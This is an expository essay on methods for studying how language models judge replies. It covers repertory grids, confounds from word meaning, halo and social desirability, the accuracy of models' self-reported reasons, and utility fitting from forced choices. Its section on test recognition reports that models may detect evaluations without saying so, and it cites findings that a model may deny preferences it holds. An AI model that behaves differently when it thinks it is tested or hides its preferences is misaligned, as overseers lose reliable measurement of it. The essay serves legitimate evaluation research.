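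A grid can still be useful if one construct fails. Yorke suggests separating the parts that stay the same from those that change. If honest–flattering passed and gentle–harsh failed, the researcher could keep the first and check which replies' ratings had changed on the second. They would then change the temperature, language and persona one at a time, and report each result as a separate grid rather than adding it to the average.

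## Does the grid measure the model's judgement or the meaning of words?

A grid can pass every stability test and still reveal little about how a model judges. Suppose that across 100 varied replies, a model's ratings for honesty, candour and respect rise together, and the overall rating rises with them. Anyone who speaks English could have predicted most of this pattern without knowing anything about the model. The most serious objection to the method starts from there:

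1. In training, a model learns which words go together in text. It learns, for instance, that people seldom call the same remark both honest and flattering, and that "honest" is usually praise.
2. This knowledge is enough to fill in a coherent grid, in which similar constructs have similar ratings and the approving poles go with high overall ratings.
3. The grid would therefore be coherent whether or not the constructs guide the model's judgements.
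4. So a coherent grid is not evidence that they do.

The argument doesn't settle whether the constructs guide the model. It is also weaker against links that word meanings don't determine, such as the one between national pride and prejudice, on which Labour and Conservative supporters disagreed. Only the second step of the argument needs evidence, and psychologists have debated a version of that step about people for decades.

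### The systematic distortion hypothesis

In 1979 the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. Shweder and D'Andrade compared how far different kinds of behaviour occurred together, how far the remembered ratings went together, and how similar the words for the behaviours were in meaning. According to *Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984), the remembered ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with word meanings but only about 0.25 with the recorded behaviour.

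In a 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp, the observers' records showed that boys who loudly expressed delight or disapproval were hardly more likely than others to talk a lot at table (a correlation of 0.08). In the later ratings, the correlation was 0.92. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that people confuse "what is like what" with what actually occurs together, and that personality traits exist largely in the minds of observers. They called this the systematic distortion hypothesis.

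Romer and Revelle blamed the records instead. The observers had usually ticked a single category for each thing they saw, so a boy shouting happily over lunch might count as loud or as talkative but not both. This makes similar kinds of behaviour look unrelated. To demonstrate the effect, Romer and Revelle had eight graduate students read 32 descriptions of invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students picked the best of eight traits for each description, and four rated it on all eight. All of them later rated the men from memory. The average correlations were:

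| | Picked one trait | Rated all eight |
|---|---|---|
| First record with word meanings | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory with word meanings | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| First record with memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Memory seemed to distort the record only for the students who had picked one trait. The others had applied the structure of the words from the start and then remembered it fairly well. The experiment shows how a false finding of distortion could arise, but it had eight participants and its "behaviour" was already in words, so it does not show that all the earlier findings were false.

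Romer and Revelle also think it is right for word meanings to shape ratings, because meanings determine which acts count as praise or criticism. This is a good defence of people's ratings of one another, but it does little for a model's grid, where the accuracy of the ratings isn't in dispute. A model that rates false praise as both flattering and evasive is using the words correctly, and it would still be doing so if it decided which replies were better entirely by their length.

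Semin and Greenslade (1985) gave a different reply in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*. They asked 225 students in Mannheim to imagine a person, usually in a particular setting such as a pub or a seminar, and to judge what the person would do and be like. Another 30 students judged how similar the words were in meaning. For six adjectives, including "lively" and "reserved", the links between ratings closely followed the similarities in meaning, with an average correlation of 0.83. For ten verbs, including "joke", "criticize" and "smoke", the average correlation was 0.24. Six adjectives form only 15 pairs, and nobody in the study observed real behaviour, but the difference is large.

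This suggests adding concrete constructs to the abstract ones in a model's grid. The researcher could add "names a fault in the plot–names no fault in the plot" alongside honest–flattering, and the pyramiding questions would tend to produce such constructs anyway. The phrase "names a fault" doesn't itself express approval. If the concrete construct predicts the overall ratings as well as honest–flattering does, the approval built into the word "honest" can't fully explain why honest–flattering predicts them.

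Including many replies that are honest but disrespectful, such as honest insults, can also help show whether the model is judging the actions. If it still gives each reply similar ratings for honesty and respect, it is probably relying on the meanings of those words.

### How much wording can predict

Computers can estimate how far wording alone accounts for people's answers. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) predicted the response patterns in surveys about leadership, motivation and work, using programs that compare the meanings of sentences. Their predictions explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance, although the programs had no information about the respondents.

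Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, ran a harder test with more varied questionnaires. They started with a text encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Encoders are poor at telling a statement from its opposite. This one gave "I am the life of the party" about the same similarity to "I make friends easily" (0.32) as to "I keep in the background" (0.35). So they trained it to give contradictory sentences negative similarities, and then trained it further on about 74,000 pairs of questionnaire items whose correlations in human samples they knew.

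Before collecting new data, they published the trained encoder's predictions for 246 other items. Across the 30,135 pairs of these items, the predictions correlated at 0.59 with the correlations found in 387 people's answers. Without the extra training, the figure was 0.33. The 0.59 reflects more than wording, because the training taught the encoder how people's answers go together. The 0.33 is probably an underestimate because of the trouble with opposites. Squaring the two figures suggests that wording accounts for somewhere between a tenth and a third of the variation in the correlations between people's answers. The trained encoder's predictions were much more accurate for questions about work (0.75) than for questions about social attitudes (0.34).

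So the second step of the objection is partly right for people, to a degree that depends on the subject. It is probably closer to right for a language model, which handles meaning much better than this encoder does. A researcher would have to measure the effect for each grid.

### Coherent answers that don't measure the intended traits

Studies that give human questionnaires to models have found both too little structure in the answers and too much. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) gave two personality questionnaires about 400 times each to three GPT models that are now very old, and once to each of 365 people. On the one questionnaire it could analyse for both people and models, the people's answers fell roughly into the expected traits. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers mostly fell into arbitrary groups, one of which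 consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items. GPT-3.5's scores for honesty and humility correlated positively with its scores for psychopathy (0.41), while in people the correlation was negative (−0.57).

The researchers treated each run as a separate person, but runs of one model differ mostly by chance, and chance differences have no structure to find. So the incoherent results are not good evidence against the objection, even though a model that answered from word meanings should at least have been coherent. A grid instead compares actions, which really do differ.

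Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, instead compared 50 different models. They gave each model 45 questionnaires, one item at a time, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first principal component of these scores explained 47.1 per cent of the variance, and the second only 12.0. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty, which measure different things in people, all correlated with the first component above 0.9.

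The component partly reflects two tendencies, one to claim inner experience and the other to agree with whatever sounds good. Some models readily agreed with statements about inner experience, such as having mental images, while others did not, but they differed less when the researchers told them to answer as a typical human. Three psychology interns rated 300 of the items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. An item's social desirability predicted its link with the component more strongly than its inner-life content did (standardised weights of −0.41 and 0.23 respectively). Models at one end of the component tend to claim inner experience, and those at the other tend to deny it and to endorse socially desirable statements. GPT-5.4 Pro was at the far end of the second group, while GPT-5.4 was near the middle. All six properties together explained only 22 per cent of the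 variance in the items' links, so it remains largely unclear why some items are more closely linked to the component than others.

So a large, tidy dimension can come from a model's habits of answering. Its habit of claiming or denying that it has experiences should matter little when it rates replies to a novelist, unless the researcher includes "myself" among the elements. Its preference for what sounds good could affect any grid.

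### Halo

Halo and word meaning both make constructs correlate, but in different patterns. Word meaning should make ratings on honest–flattering correlate with those on candid–evasive, but not with those on clear–confusing. Halo should raise a well-liked reply's ratings on all three. Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in people's ratings in 1920, and Semin and Greenslade cite a 1980 review that found no satisfactory way to detect and remove it.

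An experiment is a better remedy for halo than subtracting the overall rating from every construct, because evaluative constructs ought to follow the overall rating. The researcher can write a second version of the blunt criticism that names the same two faults but adds swear words. The new version is ruder and probably worse, but no less honest, so if the model gives it a lower rating for honesty, the drop is due to halo.

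Another check is to use constructs that have no meaning. Maul replaced the word "intelligence" in a questionnaire with the invented word "gavagai", and people's answers were highly consistent. They remained so when he used filler Latin, and even when the items were just numbers. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias, Ponce and colleagues, 2020) repeated the first experiment with 610 people, 81 per cent of whom said they had given "gavagai" a meaning. In a second study, 548 people responded to seven made-up adjectives such as "cethonit". A single dimension fitted the answers almost perfectly, but closer analysis found three groups of people: some chose the middle of the scale, some disagreed with everything, and some answered more or less at random.

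Answers can be consistent even when the words have no meaning. *Pseudo Effects* (2025), on bias in surveys about relationships, used statements that sound warm but mean almost nothing, such as "I love the snowdrop that I get from my relationship", then asked people why they had chosen their ratings and what they thought the statement meant. A grid could do the same by having the model rate every reply from "brings an unwelcome umbra" to "brings a welcome umbra" and explain its ratings. If those ratings rise with its overall ratings, the model's general impression of each reply is probably driving them. A model that answers "inapplicable" every time has recognised the nonsense, but a general impression might still influence its ratings for honesty, so the rewritten replies remain the better test.

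### Socially desirable answers

A model may rate a reply the way a decent respondent would be expected to. The component that Plisiecki and colleagues found is evidence of this, and older scores collected by Peereboom and colleagues provide some more. All three GPT models rated themselves as more agreeable, outgoing and open than people rated themselves. There were exceptions, such as GPT-3.5 also scoring higher than people on sadistic cruelty.

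This threat is hard to distinguish from a genuine result, because post-training could lead a model both to say that respectful replies are better and to actually prefer them. One control is to ask people who haven't seen the grid how desirable each pole sounds. The interns agreed fairly well on the desirability of questionnaire items. If the desirability of the poles accounts for all the links between the constructs and the overall rating, the grid has shown nothing beyond which words sound desirable.

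The researcher can also use constructs with two respectable poles, such as candid–tactful. Neither pole makes the model look better, so a steady preference for one is more informative. Asking the model to rate as a typical person would is less useful because it may bring out even more conventional answers, as Plisiecki and colleagues warn about their own instruction to answer as a human.

### Answers to a recognised test

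A prompt with one reply, two poles and a five-point scale is obviously a test, and a model that recognises this may answer more carefully than in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this recognition in six models whose activations they could read. They used 16 pairs of prompts to build a probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity from activations. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model it was talking to a real user, and in the other, that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

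They then applied the probe to real conversations and to questions from an honesty test. In each model's best layer, the probe scored a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, found no sign that the model recognised a test in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The probe's score for a question also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, so a researcher can't rule out recognition by reading a model's replies or asking it.

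The study is limited as evidence about grids. The probe may partly respond to differences in style and topic between test questions and everyday conversations, and the results don't show that a model changes its ratings when it recognises a test. The concern is still practical, though. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

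A natural control is to collect the same judgement through a request that doesn't look like a test. For example, a user could paste in two draft replies to a friend about the friend's novel and ask which one to send. If the model's choices match its overall ratings, recognising the test probably hasn't distorted those ratings much. Ratings on honest–flattering are harder to collect this way, although a user might plausibly ask whether a draft sounds insincere.

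### A baseline grid

Each of these controls deals with one threat, but a baseline grid would address the main objection directly. The researcher would have something other than the tested model fill in the same grid from the labels alone, without seeing the replies. Only what the baseline fails to reproduce would count as evidence of the tested model's judgement. This is a proposal, and its details would need testing.

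A text encoder could do this by comparing the label of each action with the two poles:

rating = similarity(action, pole rated 5) − similarity(action, pole rated 1)

For false praise on honest–flattering, the score is the similarity of "false praise" to "honest" minus its similarity to "flattering". The researcher does the same for good–bad to get an overall rating, then rescales all the scores to run from 1 to 5. Alternatively, a second language model could read the labels and give the ratings. The tested model still sees the full replies instead of the labels.

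Suppose the baseline gives the six replies the same honesty ratings as the invented grid did (1, 5, 5, 3, 2 and 5) but slightly different overall ratings:

| Overall rating | A | B | C | D | E | F | Correlation with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Tested model | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.88 |

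The correlation of 0.62 doesn't show that honesty matters to the tested model, because the labels alone produce a stronger correlation. Compared with the ratings based on labels alone, the tested model is one point more lenient towards both false praise (A) and the warm but vague reply (E), the two least honest replies. With only six actions, these two differences could easily be chance.

With a larger set of actions, the researcher could first predict the tested model's overall ratings from the baseline grid, then add the model's own construct ratings and measure how much R² rises on actions left out of the calculation. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, suggests treating a human questionnaire scale as suspect if a language model can reproduce at least 80 per cent of the variance in its answers. Liu calls the figure provisional and has no data to support it. A grid study doesn't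 need a cut-off and can just report the rise in R².

The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. An encoder may fail to reproduce a grid just because it handles opposites badly, and the tested model would then get too much credit for judgement. A second chatbot could give it too little credit, because the two models probably had similar training and may share a real way of judging. If both rate false praise as bad because it could lead the writer to send a weak book to publishers, subtracting one grid from the other removes a genuine judgement.

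A label can also contain a judgement, as "false praise" does, and the baseline then reflects that judgement. Neutral labels such as "says the novel is superb" would make the test fairer, though even these describe what the reply does.

It would make sense to run both an encoder and a chatbot and treat their results as a rough range. The version of the tested model from before post-training is a useful third baseline, if the developer has released it. It learned how words go together from the same text, so any difference between the two versions probably reflects post-training. But it also learned from that text how people judge, and it may not answer rating questions reliably.

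Even if every baseline reproduces the link between honesty and the overall rating, the model may still use the honest–flattering construct to judge actions. Only an experiment could show that it does.

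## Do the reasons a model states match the ones that move its choices?

People often sincerely explain a choice with reasons that had little to do with it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it had.

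A model might do the same with the replies to the novelist. If it usually preferred whichever reply it read last but always gave honesty as its reason, honest–flattering would be a construct it stated but didn't use to choose. Psychologists have several ways to check for this in people, and most are easier to use on a model.

### How well people know their own reasons

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application from a woman who wanted to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a car accident, and was going to meet the reader. The readers judged her on four qualities and then said how each detail had influenced them. The researchers worked out the true effects by comparing the judgements made with and without each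 detail. Another group, the observers, never saw the application and only guessed how such details would affect them. The correlations were:

| Judgement | Readers' reports with true effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, and observers were just as accurate about it (0.98). On the other three judgements, both groups made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly influence such a judgement, rather than remembering how they made it. This gives the right answer when the real cause is also a plausible one. Each correlation covers only five details, so the figures are rough, and the researchers chose situations where they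 expected people to be wrong.

Policy capturing makes a similar comparison for one person at a time. A judge assesses many cases that vary on a supplied list of features, and a regression like the one used on the grid estimates the weight of each feature. The researcher compares these weights with the ones the judge reports. The weights apply only to the question the judge answered. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors gave more weight to a patient's current pain when judging how severe a back problem was, and more to the patient's motivation when judging the risk of future disability. A model might likewise weigh features differently when judging which reply is better than when choosing which one to send.

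A 1971 review of such studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, found serious discrepancies between reported and fitted weights. Almost all the studies also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to professional training. A clinician who has learned how much each test score should count can recite the weights without observing anything about his own judgement. Nisbett and Wilson proposed asking judges for their weights before they see any cases, or for the weights an average colleague would use, and then counting only how much more accurate the judges' later reports are than those answers. The same control makes sense for a chatbot, because post-training has taught it much about what people consider a good answer.

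A judge's stated reasons may also reflect information it looked at, even if that information didn't affect its decision. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) recorded which information 30 British family doctors selected while deciding on prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of how much each item had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not what they had used. A model that discusses a reply's tone at length could similarly overstate how much tone affected its verdict.

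A mismatch can also be the researcher's fault. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the researcher may have asked for the weights badly or fitted the wrong kind of formula. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes in a table. The researchers fitted several decision rules to each person's choices, including simple rules such as deciding on a single attribute. Only 40 per cent of people used the full weighted sum that earlier studies had assumed.

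Reported and fitted weights then correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. On average, 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy scored 0.17 lower than participants did for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that others can't work out by watching.

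These results are compatible with the stockings study. A table of nine attributes shows participants every candidate reason, and all of them are plausible, whereas few people would think of position as a reason for liking stockings. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of less explicit influences. If models are similar, their reports about how honesty affects their choices deserve more trust than their reports about the effects of length or order.

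### Reports of instilled preferences

A researcher can create a preference in a model and then check whether the model reports it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now very old. They invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's options differed on five fixed attributes, which for flats included floor area and ceiling height. A computer drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He chose whichever flat had the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights.

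Next, each model made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent. The researchers estimated the weights behind these choices with logistic regression, which predicts a choice between two options from the differences between them. The estimates correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of the preferences.

In separate contexts, the researchers showed each model further pairs of options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They told it not to give its decision, so it couldn't infer the weights from its own answers. They averaged ten reports for each agent and compared them with the weights the model was using:

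| Correlation between reported and used weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports from the original model, without the instilled preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Native preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The third row shows the control, the original models, which had the same general knowledge but had never seen the agents' choices. Their reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so common sense about flats can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. To train self-report, the researchers gave each model the correct weights for 50 agents and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the halves.

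To study native preferences, the researchers used 100 new agents for whom they had instilled no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The model's reports were again fairly accurate, and training on the first 100 agents made them more so. But the control doesn't work here, because a model could use the same common-sense ideas about Valjean both to choose his cereal and to guess the weights behind the choice, and another model with those ideas might guess them equally well.

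The correlations also leave open how much detail the models could report. With weights spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that reported the correct sign for every weight but gave them all the same size would score 0.87. If it got about four out of five signs right, it would score 0.54. The models may have been able to report more than this, but the correlation alone can't establish it. The sizes matter for a grid because the researcher will usually guess that a model prefers honest replies to flattering ones, and wants to know how much weight it gives honesty relative to kindness.

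Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices correctly. If so, their reports about preferences they acquired in other ways may be less accurate.

The greatest difference from a grid is that the researchers supplied the attributes. The model saw a short table of numbers and had to say how much each one mattered, whereas with a grid it has to find the dimensions in ordinary text. Morris and colleagues also supplied the attributes, but they asked people to describe in their own words how they had chosen, which is closer to a grid. They did not analyse the answers.

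### Predicting what would change an answer

A model that knows its reasons should also know which changes to a prompt would alter its answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested this and related abilities in 18 models, using questions on maths, coding, safety and fairness. They asked each model to do nine things:

- say whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer
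- estimate how likely the edit was to do so
- pick which of three edits was most likely to
- pick which part of the prompt would affect its answer most if removed
- write an edit that would change its answer
- predict its whole answer
- estimate how often some feature, such as a particular keyword, would appear in its answers
- estimate how likely it was to be right
- recall how confident it had been

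The researchers then ran the prompts, usually several times each, and compared the model's statements with what it did. If edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, it can get a raw score of 0.95 by always predicting no change. They therefore subtracted the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only how often each outcome occurs and ignores the particular example. The result is the skill score, on which 0 means the model did no better than the dummy.

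The best average skill was 0.147, from DeepSeek V3.1. This is low, but less so than it looks on a scale up to 1, because where the dummy already scores 0.80, even a perfect model could gain only 0.20. More capable models were not consistently better. On the first task, some small and mid-range models showed more skill than several of the strongest.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a maths problem. When the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both models had said that the insertion would make no difference.

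Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake. The prompt asked how many hours two people would need for a jigsaw puzzle and told the model to give a smaller number than it calculated. In all five trials, Opus ignored this instruction and gave the correct answer, 1. When the researchers asked which part of the prompt had affected its answer most, it picked the instruction. Removing the instruction changed none of the answers, but removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five. Nisbett and Wilson found much the same in people who read a passage from a novel about a baby's death. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86 per cent said the description had increased the emotional impact, but people who read a version without it were just as moved.

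Like Plunkett and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues improved the scores with training. They then asked trained models to predict each other's behaviour. If a model's reports drew on privileged access to its own workings, it should predict itself better than another model can, just as Morris's participants outdid their observers. But the Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than Llama did. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was predicting itself.

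The evidence is mixed. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves when they estimated how often edits would change their answers. Plunkett and colleagues also describe earlier work by Binder and colleagues, in which trained models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. Since the advantage is inconsistent, a researcher can't assume it for a grid. It would be sensible to ask a second model how the tested model weighs honesty, kindness and respect. If the second model is as accurate, the tested model's account may still be true, but it gives no evidence of self-knowledge.

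### Testing constructs on new choices

Both lines of research suggest testing a grid against choices made separately from it. In the new-choice test, the model first rates a fresh set of replies on its constructs. In other contexts, it sees the same replies in pairs and picks the better one, without any mention of the constructs and with each pair in both orders. The differences in ratings should predict the picks:

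P(first reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …)))

Each d is the difference between the two replies on one construct, and each b is that construct's weight. The researcher estimates the weights from some of the choices and tests them on pairs of replies not used in the estimate.

Reported weights can go through the same test. Suppose reply G is a curt list of faults, rated 5 for honesty, 2 for kindness and 3 for respect. Reply H is warm and mentions one trivial fault, and is rated 2, 5 and 4. The weights from the invented grid (0.39, 0.45 and 0.31) put H ahead by about half a point, because 0.39 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 − 0.31 × 1 is −0.49. If the model says that honesty makes up 60 per cent of its judgement and kindness and respect 20 per cent each, those weights put G ahead by 1.0. If the model then picks H, only the grid's weights predicted its choice. Pairs like this are worth seeking out,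 since both sets of weights would predict the same choice for most pairs.

The way a model is asked for its weights matters too. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked home buyers in an imaginary market to rate each attribute's importance from 1 to 9 and also to divide 100 per cent among the attributes. A model can rate honesty, kindness and respect as all extremely important on the first scale, but on the second, giving more to one leaves less for the others. Their method of estimating weights also allows for people who prefer a mid-sized house, which would help with constructs such as short–long, where a model may prefer something in between.

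A weighted sum may be the wrong formula. For example, a model could reject any reply that contains a falsehood and choose the kindest of those that remain. The formula would then fail on pairs where a very kind reply contains a small lie. The researcher should also fit a few rules of this kind, as Morris and colleagues did, and ask the model which one it follows.

As with the odd-one-out picks, how well the constructs can predict the model's choices is limited by how consistently the model repeats them. The constructs should predict those choices better than the word count, the baseline grid and the second model's guesses about the weights. Even if they do, the model may not use them when it chooses.

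### Changing one construct at a time

The single-change test looks for used constructs by rewriting a reply so that it moves on one construct and stays put on the rest.

Comparing false praise (A) with gentle criticism (C) shows why a rewrite is necessary. In the invented grid, C is rated 5 for honesty and A is rated 1, and C's overall rating is three points higher. But C is also rated one point higher for both kindness and respect. The regression formula attributes about 1.6 points of the overall difference to honesty and 0.8 to kindness and respect combined. C also includes a useful suggestion, which the grid has no row for.

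The obvious way to make C less honest is to replace its two criticisms with false compliments about the plot and the characters, while keeping the real strength, the suggestion and the length. But this also makes the reply more pleasant to read and less useful, because the writer no longer learns what to fix. If the overall rating falls, the loss of useful advice could be the reason, and if it stays the same, the pleasantness may have made up for the dishonesty. This problem is general because the same words often place a reply on several constructs. "The characters are flat" makes C honest, informative and slightly painful, so removing the honesty changes the other two as well.

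Another approach leaves the reply alone and changes what its writer believes. The researcher shows the model the weak novel and one of the two replies, with a note that the person replying privately thinks the book is either weak or superb. The overall ratings might be:

| | Privately thinks it weak | Privately thinks it superb |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 2 | 4 |
| Gentle criticism | 5 | 3 |

The two sincere replies (praise from someone who thinks the novel is superb, and criticism from someone who thinks it is weak) average 4.5 and the two insincere ones average 2.5, so sincerity adds two points. A general preference for criticism over praise can't explain the difference, because each average includes one reply of each kind. But the note draws attention to sincerity, which the model might weigh less in an ordinary conversation. The test also covers only part of honesty, since the praise is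 untrue whatever its writer believes.

A single rewrite is unlikely to change only honesty, so the researcher should use several with different side effects. One could insert a false compliment, another could remove a true criticism, and a third could use the private note. If all three lower the overall rating, dishonesty is the most likely common cause. Rewrites of a similar size that don't affect honesty, such as a change in word order, would show how much the rating changes for other reasons.

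The researcher should also check each rewrite before using it. Zeng and colleagues had a helper model write edits meant either to change another model's answer or to leave it unchanged. Their system kept the edits that had the intended effect and revised or discarded the many that didn't. In a grid study, selecting rewrites by their effect on the overall rating would assume what the researcher wants to find out. The researcher should instead select them by their ratings on the constructs, without looking at the overall ratings.

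The tested model's ratings aren't enough for this check because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression changes how specific qualities are rated. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating, although they were essentially the same in both. The second group even said that these traits had made them like him less. If a model's kindness rating falls after a rewrite that was meant to reduce only honesty, the reply may really be less kind, or a lower overall judgment of the reply may have reduced the rating. Having people or other models compare the two versions on kindness alone can help to tell which.

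A researcher who has a few reliable rewrites can combine them, much as Nisbett and Bellows combined the details of the job application. Five features, each present or absent, give 32 versions of a reply, and every feature occurs equally often with and without each of the others. A regression on the 32 overall ratings then estimates how much each feature by itself changes the rating. Before running the regression, the researcher can ask the model to predict the effect of adding or removing each feature, and have a second model make the same predictions.

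## What does a grid add to inferring values from choices?

The tests in the previous section start from constructs and check them against choices. Many researchers leave out the constructs. They offer a model pairs of options, record its choices, and fit a number, called a utility, to each option so that the differences between utilities predict which option the model picks.

### Fitting a utility to each option

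A standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which u stands for utility:

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Suppose a model picks gentle criticism over blunt criticism 73 per cent of the time. The formula then puts their utilities 1 apart, because 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. If the model also picks blunt criticism over false praise 73 per cent of the time, those two are 1 apart as well. Gentle criticism is then 2 above false praise, so the model should pick it over false praise 88 per cent of the time. If the model does so only 60 per cent of the time, no three utilities fit all the choices exactly, and the software finds the closest fit.

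The formula matches the one for the new-choice test, except that each reply has a single number instead of a weighted sum of construct ratings. That number measures how much the model favours the reply, but not how much honesty, kindness or anything else contributes to that preference.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that must answer with a single piece of text, such as A or B, selects it by exactly this kind of formula. Some utility gap will therefore always match the choices between one pair of options, so a good fit to one pair means little. The test should be whether an option keeps its utility when it is paired with a different rival.

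### The claim that models have coherent values

Much of the later work responds to *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, all now old, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. These form 124,750 pairs, so a program picked which pairs to ask about, favouring those whose outcomes it had seldom compared and whose utilities seemed close. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the outcomes.

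Their formula, a Thurstonian model, gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. If the variances are 2, this falls to 69 per cent. The formula can thus allow for a model being unsettled about some outcomes.

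Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They concluded that value systems had emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense".

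Some of the values were disturbing. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life had the same utility as about ten American lives. The researchers calculated this ratio by fitting a curve for each country, U = a ln(N) + b, where U is utility and N is the number of lives saved. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. A grid that relied on the model's descriptions of itself could miss the preference too.

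They also ran a principal component analysis on utilities for 150 American policies, which separated left from right. But the analysis compared models with simulated politicians, so its components describe how respondents differ, as do the five factors Ye and colleagues found.

### Do forced choices manufacture preferences?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used rating scales to repeat the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, across 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but answered "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format of the question.

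Mazeika and colleagues offer a partial reply. Some models, when they have no clear preference, always pick whichever option is labelled A. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit the model's choices much better. So a forced choice can register indifference. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both directions, so a completely indifferent model should have shown no overall preference on the four-point scale. GPT-4o did show one, which suggests that it leaned towards some countries when it had to choose but treated lives as equal when it was allowed to.

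Which of these is relevant depends on the situation. A chatbot discussing foreign aid can answer "no preference", but a system that must send one ambulance to one of two places has to choose. The neutral answer may also be a socially desirable one that the model learned in post-training.

The Bradley–Terry formula also treats a consistent preference as a strong one. If a model always chooses the shorter of two nearly identical replies to break a tie, the formula will put their utilities very far apart. The overall ratings in a grid offer a check, because the model rates each reply separately and could give both a 4.

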